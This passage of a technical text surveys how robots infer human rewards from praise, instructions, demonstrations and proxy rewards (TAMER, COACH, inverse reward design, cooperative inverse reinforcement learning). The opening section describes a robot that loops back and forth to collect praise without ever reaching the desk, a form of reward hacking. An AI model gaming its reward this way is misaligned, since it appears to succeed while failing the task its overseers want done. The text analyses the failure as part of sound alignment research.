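The most obvious way to use praise is to treat it as the reward. The person gives +1 for good steps and negative numbers for bad ones, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. But a learner can get a high total without doing the task.

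Suppose someone gives the office robot +1 for every step towards the desk and −0.5 for every step away, and the robot's discount factor is 0.9. When the robot is one step from the desk, finishing earns +1 and ends the task. If it steps back and forward for ever instead, it earns

$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.1.$$

So the robot never reaches the desk. The simulated bicycle that circled its starting point had the same problem, but here the person causes it with sensible feedback. To prevent it, the person would have to punish each backward step by at least 0.71. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported in 2019 that people teaching a simulated dog did give feedback that created loops of this kind. People seem to use praise to tell the learner which action is right, without checking whether the learner could collect it indefinitely by repeating a sequence of actions.

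Three well-known methods avoid this problem. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, trains a model to predict how much praise the person would give each action in each state. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted praise, without adding up future praise. When the robot is one step from the desk, the model predicts +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so the robot finishes the task. Ignoring future praise makes sense if the person has already thought about an action's consequences before judging it, because adding up their judgements would count those consequences again.

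TAMER assumes that the person's judgement of an action stays roughly the same during training. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, assumes instead that people judge an action relative to the learner's current policy. In this reading, praise estimates the advantage of the action,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. The learner multiplies the feedback by the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and changes its policy in that direction. Praised actions become more probable and punished ones less so. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these changes increase the policy's expected return.

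Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats each piece of feedback as a label that says whether the action was right. Suppose the labels are correct with probability $C$, and an action has received $\Delta$ more positive than negative ones. The probability that it is right is then

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1 - C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, one positive label gives a probability of 0.80, and three give 0.985. The learner multiplies these probabilities by those of a policy it learns from ordinary reward, so it can still improve where nobody gives feedback.

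The readings disagree even about a single route. Suppose a person with $w = 0$ is training a robot that at first takes route C 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its average return is −9. Later it takes route A 90% of the time and B otherwise, for an average of −4.2. Here is how route B looks in each period:

| Quantity | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Return of route B | −6 | −6 |
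| Advantage of route B | +3 | −1.8 |
| Is route B the best route? | No | No |

Only the advantage changes sign, so a person who judges by advantage would praise route B early on and punish it later. This feedback would look inconsistent if the learner were designed for fixed judgements. In the paper that introduced COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a simulated dog, and found that the workers' feedback on an action depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. Jeon and colleagues take this as evidence that people reward and punish a machine according to how well it does relative to their expectations.

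This habit can cause a learner to abandon good behaviour. Suppose that early in training, the person praises route B every time the robot takes it. When the robot discovers route A, they praise it five times, then come to expect it and say nothing. If the robot counts silence as zero, its average for A falls to 0.1 after 50 walks, while its average for B is still 1. A learner that chose the route with the highest average would go back to B until the person had punished it often enough. COACH avoids this because silence doesn't change the policy.

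A trainer's silence can be informative. Some trainers praise right actions and ignore wrong ones, while others criticize wrong actions and ignore right ones. If a trainer stays silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, silence is 4.5 times as probable after a wrong action as after a right one. In 2014, Loftin and colleagues designed a learner that uses the trainer's strategy to interpret silence.

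TAMER, COACH and policy shaping produce behaviour directly, so they don't need the person's reward function. To infer one, Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as comparisons. Praise means the person prefers what the robot did to what they expected it to do, and punishment means the reverse. The learner can't see what the person expected, which is one of the two options being compared.

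If the robot takes route B and the person praises it, how much the praise reveals about their view of the rug depends on which route they expected. If they expected route A, the praise is as informative as choosing B over A in a comparison. If they expected route C, it reveals nothing about the rug. A learner that wrongly assumed the person expected A would be fairly sure that they disliked rugs, when they were only pleased that the robot hadn't gone round the whole room.

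People also react without meaning to teach. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people's faces as they watched a machine perform a task badly. They trained a neural network to relate these reactions to what had happened, allowing for the same three readings of feedback: reward, advantage, or whether the action was optimal. The network could rank events in the task by reward from people's faces alone, and live reactions helped the machine improve. People give this feedback without effort, but someone must first collect reactions to events whose reward is already known.

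### What an instruction adds

Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as a choice from the sentences the person could have said. Each sentence represents a random choice among the trajectories that fit it. "Keep off the rug" fits routes B and C, which have an average reward of −8 whatever $w$ is. Suppose the person could also have said "take the shortest way", which fits only A, or "go to the desk", which fits all three. With $\beta = 1$, someone with $w = 0$ would say "keep off the rug" 1.7% of the time, and someone with $w = 3$ would say it 61% of the time. Hearing it raises the machine's belief that $w = 3$ from 0.50 to 0.97.

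The learner can draw this conclusion because it considers the instructions the person could have given but didn't. A robot that stands still also obeys "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Instructions can also help a learner interpret demonstrations. Someone who takes route B might dislike the rug or enjoy the view from the window. If they also say "keep off the rug", the learner knows which feature to pay attention to. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a neural network that computes a reward from the state and the instruction.

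In their task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers for positions and angles. For each demonstration and instruction, a large language model (GPT-4o) marks which of these numbers matter. Training then works as follows:

1. Fit the reward to the demonstrations with the maximum entropy objective, using sampled trajectories.
2. Change one irrelevant number at random and measure how much the learned reward changes.
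3. Penalise that change, so that the network learns to ignore the number.

If $I$ is the set of irrelevant numbers, the average penalty for a trajectory is

$$\sum_{j \in I} \sum_{s \in \tau} \mathbb{E}\,\big|\Delta_j r_\theta(s, \ell)\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $\Delta_j r_\theta$ is the change in the learned reward when the $j$-th number of the state changes at random. A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, that deletes information the reward needs. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still persuade the network to use it.

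To reach the same accuracy in simulation, a baseline that used instructions without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and a method that deleted the irrelevant numbers needed up to 33% more. Accuracy is how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher.

Hwang and colleagues also tried vague instructions such as "stay away". They gave another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, the person probably meant "stay away from the laptop". GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. On preferences that weren't in the training data, the full method chose the better trajectory 21% more often than the baseline trained on the vague instructions.

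The method also beat the baseline on 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. When the researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories, the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best one was 45% smaller with their method than with the baseline. With perfect information about which numbers mattered, the gap was 59% smaller, so the language model's mistakes still had a noticeable effect. Only two experts provided the demonstrations, and all the preferences concerned five features the researchers had chosen. It's hard to know how well a language model would pick out the relevant features in a busy kitchen.

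### A reward function as evidence

Even a reward function that someone writes by hand can be wrong outside the situations they had in mind. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the learner treats the written reward, called a proxy reward, as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environments where they test them. If $\tilde r$ is the proxy and $r$ the true reward, then

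$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[r(\tau) \mid \tilde r]\big),$$

where the expectation is over the trajectories that the machine takes in the test environments when it follows $\tilde r$.

Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 per step and doesn't mention rugs. If they tested it in an office with the rug in place, they would have watched the robot walk across it. If they could choose only between proxies with $w = 0$ and $w = 3$, a designer who minded the rug being walked on would have kept this one ($w = 0$) only 1.8% of the time, compared with 88% for one who didn't mind. The learner's belief in $w = 3$ therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.02. If the test office had no rug, both designers would have been equally likely to keep the proxy, and the belief stays at 0.50. In that case, the rug penalty might be missing only because nobody thought about rugs.

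Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this with cautious planning. The machine samples several rewards from its posterior and chooses the trajectory whose worst result under any of them is best:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \min_i r_i(\tau).$$

In the office, the worst result is −10 for routes A and C and −6 for B, so the robot takes B, round the rug. It would do this even if it gave $w = 3$ a probability of only 0.2, although route A would then have the better average. In the original simulations, designers had tested their rewards on maps without lava, and the cautious machine avoided lava when it met some. But the machine cannot tell lava from a harmless doormat if both are new, so it may avoid everything unfamiliar. The worst case is also meaningful only if the sampled rewards share a scale and a zero point, which behaviour does not determine.

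Further feedback can make such caution unnecessary. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A proxy that worked in two training environments still left many of the 1,371 candidate rewards possible, and these led to different behaviour in two new environments. After the human improved one of the robot's trajectories and answered one comparison, all the remaining rewards led to the correct behaviour in all four environments. The example was constructed and the human's answers were perfect, but it shows why a rough proxy can be a good start.

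### What a room reveals

Shah and colleagues observed in 2019 that a room people have lived in already reflects what they want, so a robot can learn from it even when they are absent. In one of their simulations, the robot's programmed reward covered only its destination, but it learned to go around a vase. The vase was still intact although someone had been walking about the room, so that person had probably taken care not to break it.

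To make this inference, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have produced the present state:

$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s} P(\tau \mid r).$$

Suppose the office rug would show any footprint but has none, and the learner knows that someone has crossed the room once. That person must have taken route B or C. The probability of this is 0.121 if $w$ is 0 and 0.982 if $w$ is 3. The learner's belief in $w = 3$ therefore rises to 0.89, the same as if it had seen the walk.

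Usually, though, the learner won't know how much has happened. If there is an even chance that nobody has crossed the room since the last cleaning, the belief rises only to 0.64. The learner also can't use this method to tell whether people care about things that stay the same without any effort, such as a ceiling free of footprints.

Jeon and colleagues give a slightly different formula, in which the person chooses the state of the room directly and each state's reward is the average over all the pasts that could have led to it. For the office, this raises the belief in $w = 3$ to 0.98 instead of 0.89. The average gives the wasteful route C as much weight as B, so keeping the rug clean seems to have taken more effort than it did, and the person seems to care more about it.

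### When signals aren't independent

Multiplying the likelihoods of different signals assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. This is reasonable if the learner controls their order, for example by collecting demonstrations and then asking for comparisons, but less so when a person reacts freely.

Someone may need three quick nudges to guide a robot off the rug. A learner that treats each nudge as a separate choice of route B over A raises its belief in $w = 3$ to 0.998, while one that treats them as parts of one decision raises it only to 0.89. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore interprets connected corrections together, which earlier online methods didn't do.

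Independence also fails when the person can choose between kinds of feedback, because the kinds they didn't use are informative too. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. Suppose the learner with the parcel assigns equal probability to three explanations: the person doesn't mind the rug, they mind it, or they don't mind it but don't want the parcel. If they can only press the off switch or leave it, pressing it raises the probability of the third explanation to 0.52. If they could also have redirected the robot to route B but still pressed the switch, the probability rises to 0.88, because someone who only wanted to protect the rug would probably have redirected the robot and still got their parcel.

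In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, learners inferred the reward more accurately when they took into account the meta-choice, which is the person's choice of what kind of feedback to give. But when the person chose the kind of feedback at random, learners that assumed the choice was deliberate did considerably worse. Someone may press the off switch rather than push the robot's arm just because the switch is closer, so it seems safer to ignore the meta-choice unless there is evidence that the person weighs up the options.

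Speech and physical corrections often depend on each other because people explain what they are doing. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, handle this by interpreting what someone says in the light of the push that accompanied it. One language model identifies the features that the person is talking about. Another estimates how much each weight should change and how confident it is. If $\Lambda$ is the learner's confidence in its current weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate from speech, the weight changes by

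$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1} \times \text{push} + \frac{1}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1} \times \text{speech}.$$

Suppose a push suggests raising $w$ by 2, speech suggests raising it by 3, and $\Lambda$ is 1. If the remark is clear ($\sigma^2 = 0.1$), $w$ rises by 2.9, close to the speech value, but if it is vague ($\sigma^2 = 10$), $w$ rises by only 2.1, close to the push value. When the person isn't talking about a feature, $\Lambda$ is high for that feature and its weight barely changes, which prevents much of the accidental learning from pushes.

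In a driving simulator with a traffic cone and a puddle, this method had an average error of 0.08 in the normalised reward weights, compared with 0.59 for pushes alone. The estimate from speech alone was nearly as accurate in simulation, because the simulated people described the features directly. The fifteen real people who tried it often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature. With them, the combined method had significantly lower error than either pushes or speech alone. They also preferred it overall, although they didn't find it significantly easier to use than pushing without speaking.

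### Which kind of feedback to ask for

A learner can also choose between kinds of feedback by expected information gain, minus a penalty for the person's time. Jeon and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight simulated grid worlds, using 50 true rewards and allowing 10 questions for each. Instead of information gain, they measured how many candidate rewards an answer would rule out. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the reward down further. The best strategy was to start with demonstrations and then switch to comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari games.

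The office example shows why this order works. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and $w$ could be any number. The first demonstration of route B shows that $w$ is at least 1. Every later demonstration will also be route B, so it will add no information. But the learner can still find out whether $w$ is below or above 3 by asking whether the person prefers A or C, even though they would never choose either over B.

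The best time to switch could be quite different with real people, because the simulated people gave perfect answers and the reward depended on only three known features. Someone's first demonstration on an unfamiliar robot may be poor, while a comparison is easy from the start. Using several kinds of feedback also makes the learner harder to build. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods either needed prior information about the tasks the person had in mind or had to run reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both are inconvenient when someone is waiting next to the robot for it to respond.

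## What changes when the person is deliberately teaching?

Most methods so far assume that a person demonstrating a task is just doing it. But someone who knows that a machine is watching may act differently in order to be understood. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three blocks on a table. The red and green blocks are close together and the blue one is further away. A person wants to teach a robot to put blue next to green. If they move the blue block to the other two, the robot can't tell whether it was supposed to end up near green or near red. A good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead.

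A literal learner assumes that the person is only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes that the person is choosing actions in order to teach, and draws conclusions from that choice as well.

### Choosing the most convincing route

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher who considers what a literal learner would conclude from each possible trajectory. If $P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid \tau)$ is the literal learner's belief in the reward $r$ after seeing the trajectory $\tau$, the teacher shows $\tau$ with probability

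$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{lit}}(r \mid \tau')^{\alpha}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how carefully the teacher chooses. At $\alpha = 0$ they pick at random, and at $\alpha = 1$ they pick each trajectory with probability proportional to the belief it would produce. As $\alpha$ grows, they get closer to always picking the most convincing one. A pragmatic learner uses this formula in Bayes' rule instead of the Boltzmann formula.

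Here are the three office routes with an even prior, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$:

| Route | Literal learner's belief in $w = 3$ | Shown by a teacher with $w = 0$ | Shown by a teacher with $w = 3$ | Pragmatic learner's belief in $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 97.6% | 0.02% | below 0.001 |
| B | 0.89 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.98 |
| C | 0.89 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.98 |

Someone who doesn't mind the rug takes route B 12% of the time when just doing the task, but would show it only 1.2% of the time when teaching, because route B would give the wrong impression. The pragmatic learner can therefore be more confident than the literal one, provided the teacher is careful enough. With $\alpha = 1$, the pragmatic learner's belief would be only 0.84, lower than the literal learner's.

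The table also shows a flaw in the model. In the model, a teacher who minds the rug is as likely to show the 10-step route C as the 6-step route B, because both routes convince a literal learner equally well and the formula ignores how long they are. Few people would take such a long detour when a shorter one teaches the same thing.

Later models include the cost. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, a teacher has two aims at once, like a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to tie them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a similar model, which they take from a 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues. Their teacher receives the ordinary reward for each step plus a bonus for informing the learner:

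$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \kappa\,\big[b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\big],$$

where $b_t(r)$ is the literal learner's belief in the true reward at time $t$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4, so that moving the learner from complete disbelief to certainty is worth four steps of walking. If the teacher chooses among whole routes by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, someone who minds the rug now shows B 98% of the time and C only 2%. A pragmatic learner who sees B puts a probability of 0.996 on $w = 3$.

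### How people show a task

Ho and colleagues tested their original model in two online experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them.

Some routes reveal the goal sooner than others. If someone goes right and then up, the first half of the walk looks like a trip to the goal in the lower right corner, while going up first rules that goal out early. Participants took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3 when showing and 1.05 times when doing, even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway. The model did not predict that people in the "show" group would swerve more often on the way to the lower right corner, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight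 for it.

In the second experiment, a grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe, with a reward of 0, or dangerous, with a reward of −2, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own walk to the goal. The "show" group also earned whatever points a learner would get on a different grid after seeing their demonstration.

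The "do" group took efficient routes. The "show" group visited a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the "do" group. A standard reward-inference algorithm, which did not account for teaching, also recovered more accurate rewards from the "show" demonstrations.

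Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, so the extra loops didn't lose anyone points, and the two groups earned the same number. These experiments support the idea that people choose informative routes, but they don't show how much reward people would give up to do so.

People can also make use of knowing that someone is teaching them. In a follow-up study, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues gave observers recorded demonstrations by people who were either just doing a task or trying to show it. They told observers either that the demonstrator was trying to communicate or that the demonstrator wasn't. Observers learned more when the demonstrator had meant to show the task, and also when they believed the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

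### A game with one reward

Ho and colleagues assume the person wants to teach. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead derive teaching from a shared interest in the result. They describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$. At each step, both players choose an action and see what the other did.

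A better-informed robot earns more reward for both the person and itself, which gives the person a reason to be informative and the robot a reason to learn. The game doesn't include a separate reward for teaching or learning. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

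Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The person performs best by making two staples. But if the robot assumes that it is watching an expert, it can infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person instead made one item of each kind, the robot would infer that the person is indifferent.

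| The person makes | Their reward | The robot makes | Its reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The person should give up 0.02 in their own turn to gain 4.1 in the robot's. In general, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, which is less than the 51 from making one of each when $\theta$ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert working alone would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Even if the robot knows this, its best response to seeing one of each is still to make 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

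The most informative demonstration therefore isn't always the one that performs the task best, even when the learner is designed to assume that it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption.

They also tested this in simulated grids, where the learner used the maximum entropy method. The simulated expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there. The simulated teacher chose the trajectory that maximised

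$$\theta \cdot f(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert f_\theta - f(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the average feature counts that the learner would expect from someone with the true reward. This rule led the teacher to visit several good areas in a single trajectory. Over 500 random reward functions, the learner inferred the reward more accurately from the teacher and performed better afterwards.

A learner was easiest to teach when it expected a moderate amount of noise. It learned nothing with $\beta$ near 0, where it expected almost pure noise. With a very high $\beta$, where it expected almost none, the teacher couldn't show it which reward was right when many rewards had the same best trajectory.

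The game's solution is a pair of strategies, one for the person and one for the robot, and it is best only if both follow it. An engineer can program the robot to follow its strategy but can't program the person. The pair is also hard to calculate, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster exact method that also works for people who aren't perfectly rational. The method made it possible to solve larger games, in which the person still taught and the robot did better by recognising the teaching.

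*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the game leaves out important details. In an efficient solution, the person could send $\theta$ to the robot, and both would then do ordinary reinforcement learning. Real people can't do this because they don't have their reward function written down as a list of numbers. The game assumes that the person knows $\theta$, so it explains why someone would communicate a preference but not how they would put it into a form the robot can use.

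Another open problem is how many layers of reasoning a robot needs. A teacher could anticipate a pragmatic learner, who could anticipate that teacher, and so on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stops after four players: an expert working alone, a learner who assumes such an expert, a person who teaches that learner, and a robot that interprets the teaching. This is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium for the class of problems in the paper.

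### What if the person isn't teaching?

A pragmatic learner makes all these gains only if the person is actually teaching. Milli and Dragan illustrate the risk with someone who can cross a lawn or walk on the pavement beside it. If grass is allowed, a person who is only doing the task takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner now gives "forbidden" a probability of two thirds. A pragmatic learner becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed it if it were allowed. That conclusion is wrong if grass was allowed and the person, who was only doing the task, happened to choose the pavement.

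Milli and Dragan prove a general result about this. Let $H_0$ be a person who is only doing the task and $R_0$ the literal learner, which responds as well as possible to $H_0$. Let $H_1$ be a teacher who does at least as well with the literal learner as $H_0$ would, and $R_1$ the pragmatic learner, which responds as well as possible to $H_1$. If $U$ is their shared payoff, then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1).$$

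The first and last inequalities hold because each learner is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because teaching a literal learner works better than just doing the task. So a literal learner with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic learner with someone who isn't teaching.

The office example follows the same order. The table gives the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the learner's final belief in the true $w$ after learning from the teacher with $\alpha = 2$. Lower is better, and a learner that stuck to its prior would score 0.69.

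| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| The person is teaching | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The person is only doing the task | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The loss from wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is 0.08 here, compared with 0.04 from wrongly assuming that they are just doing the task. A learner that must commit to one assumption should choose the pragmatic one, that the person is teaching, only when the probability of teaching is above about 68%.

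However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first mistake is always worse in this sense. It ranks total payoffs, and a literal learner with a teacher does well partly because a teacher's demonstrations are better. Suppose two routes are equally good for everyone, so a doer's choice between them reveals nothing, but teachers use the choice as an agreed signal. A literal learner misses the signal. A pragmatic learner that has to guess the reward from a doer's choice would be right half the time, which is no worse than the literal learner. The theorem establishes that the literal learner's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic learner's, which is a good reason to prefer the literal learner when nobody knows whether the person is teaching.

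Milli and Dragan then ran both learners on the human demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with the "do" group than the literal learner did with the "show" group. But the pragmatic learner also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one with the "show" group, where it should have had the advantage. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in some way that made the pragmatic learner less accurate.

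One explanation is that many people in the "show" group were only partly teaching. The teaching model described 70% of them better than the doing model did, while the doing model described 90% of the "do" group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still more accurate in the simulation, so the mixture explains only part of its poor result with real people.

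To improve the pragmatic learner, Milli and Dragan gave it a more accurate model of teachers, which treats their behavior as a mixture of teaching and doing. The new model predicted people's actions much better, but the learner's inferences didn't improve. They prove that a model can be better at predicting demonstrations and worse at inferring rewards, using an example with nine observations of people with two possible rewards. One model matches the frequency of every demonstration exactly and the other gets two of the frequencies wrong, but the second gives the true rewards a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

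This happens because the learner's prior gives the two rewards equal probability, although one occurs twice as often as the other in the data, and the second model's errors partly cancel that mistake. A learner with the right prior would do best with the accurate model. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't show that the same thing went wrong with the human demonstrations.

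In the follow-up experiment, however, human observers learned more when they believed that the demonstrator was communicating, so interpreting a demonstration as teaching can help. Perhaps people's sense of how others teach is more accurate than the formula. If so, the problem is the learner's model of teachers, and a better model might make pragmatic learning worthwhile. Milli and Dragan had no such model for the machine, and their results suggest that fitting people's actions more closely isn't enough to find one.

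Milli and Dragan propose making machines easier to teach instead of making them assume more about the teacher. In the office, this approach gets most of the benefit. When the person starts teaching, a literal learner's average penalty falls from 0.23 to 0.10. Switching to a pragmatic learner lowers it by only another 0.04, to 0.06.

### Machines that teach machines

Researchers can control whether an artificial teacher's demonstrations are meant to teach. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues first trained a teacher to reach many goals, then gave its demonstrations to a learner that wasn't told which goal each one was for. A naive teacher received a reward only for reaching the goal, while a pedagogical teacher received an extra reward when it could infer its goal from its own trajectory.

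The simplest task was to draw two balls from a box. Drawing pink and then orange achieves only goal 1, while drawing orange and then pink achieves both goals 1 and 2. The naive teacher used both sequences to demonstrate goal 1, but the pedagogical teacher always drew pink first. The naive teacher could infer its own goal from 82% of its demonstrations, and the pedagogical teacher from 100%. These figures measure how clear the demonstrations were to the teachers that produced them, not how often a learner understood them.

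*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) used the same task to test a learner that looks for signs of teaching. Most of the balls in the box are purple. If the teacher repeatedly draws fewer purple balls than chance would produce, the learner concludes that purple balls don't help reach a goal. This pragmatic learner did better than a literal one when the teacher was pedagogical.

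The larger experiment used simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 goals, such as stacks and pyramids. The researchers picked 500 situations in which a single demonstration could fit two goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations of the two goals had the same result 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher. The table shows how the learners did:

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
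|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% |

Teaching helped most when demonstrations were scarce. In the third row, the pragmatic learner did much better than the literal one even with a naive teacher. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning in this experiment. The learner never assumes that the teacher is teaching, so it can't make the mistake they warn about. It earns an extra reward for acting in ways that make its own goals recognisable, and this improves the policy it uses to interpret the teacher.

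The teacher and learner in this experiment also had identical bodies and the same kind of neural network, so whatever was clear to the teacher was likely to be clear to the learner. A person can't count on this with a robot, which may perceive the room differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game to study what happens when a teacher and a learner perceive things differently. The mismatch hurt teaching with words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A robot that can't tell the rug from the floor may not understand "keep off the rug", but it can still follow someone along route B without knowing why they went that way.

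## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

A newcomer to the office doesn't know that route B exists, so they take route A across the rug. A learner that assumes they chose among all three routes, with $\beta = 1$ and an even prior, lowers its belief in $w = 3$ from 0.50 to 0.02. Someone who minded the rug and knew all three routes would almost always have gone around it. But the newcomer knew only routes A and C, and someone with $w = 3$ finds those equally bad and takes each half the time. A learner with the correct choice set therefore lowers its belief only to 0.33.

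More walks of this kind make the wrong answer more certain. Suppose the newcomer does mind the rug, and takes A five times and C five times. A learner with the correct choice set now gives odds of about ten billion to one that $w$ is 3. The learner with the wrong choice set gives $w = 3$ a probability of about 1 in 9,000.

This is misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person really behaves. The learner could have noticed it, because five walks along C in ten are very improbable under either value of $w$. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidate values of $w$ with one another, so the learner needs a separate check to find out that none of them fits.

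### Options the person didn't have

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. If a robot assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet, it infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

To see how much harm such mistakes do, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. They gave the person and the learner different choice sets, drawn at random, and measured how much return the robot lost compared with one that knew the correct set:

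| The learner's choice set | Who has the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all the person's options and more | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
| Leaves out some options and adds others | Both | −0.001 |
| Contains all the person's options and more | Only the learner | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some options and adds others | Only the learner | 2.06 |

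The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose a newcomer knows only route C and a 14-step route round the back, and takes C because it is shorter. If the learner lists only routes A, B and C, then C is the longest route on its list. It will favour a reward for people who enjoy walking, if its candidate rewards include one. In one simulation, a person who disliked both lava and long trips took the less bad of two poor routes, and the learner inferred that they wanted more lava and longer trips.

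Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a choice set that is too large rather than too small. That avoids the case in the last row, but it wouldn't have helped with the newcomer who took route A. The learner's choice set was already larger than the newcomer's, and the learner went wrong because the newcomer lacked the best option.

### Can behaviour reveal the decision rule?

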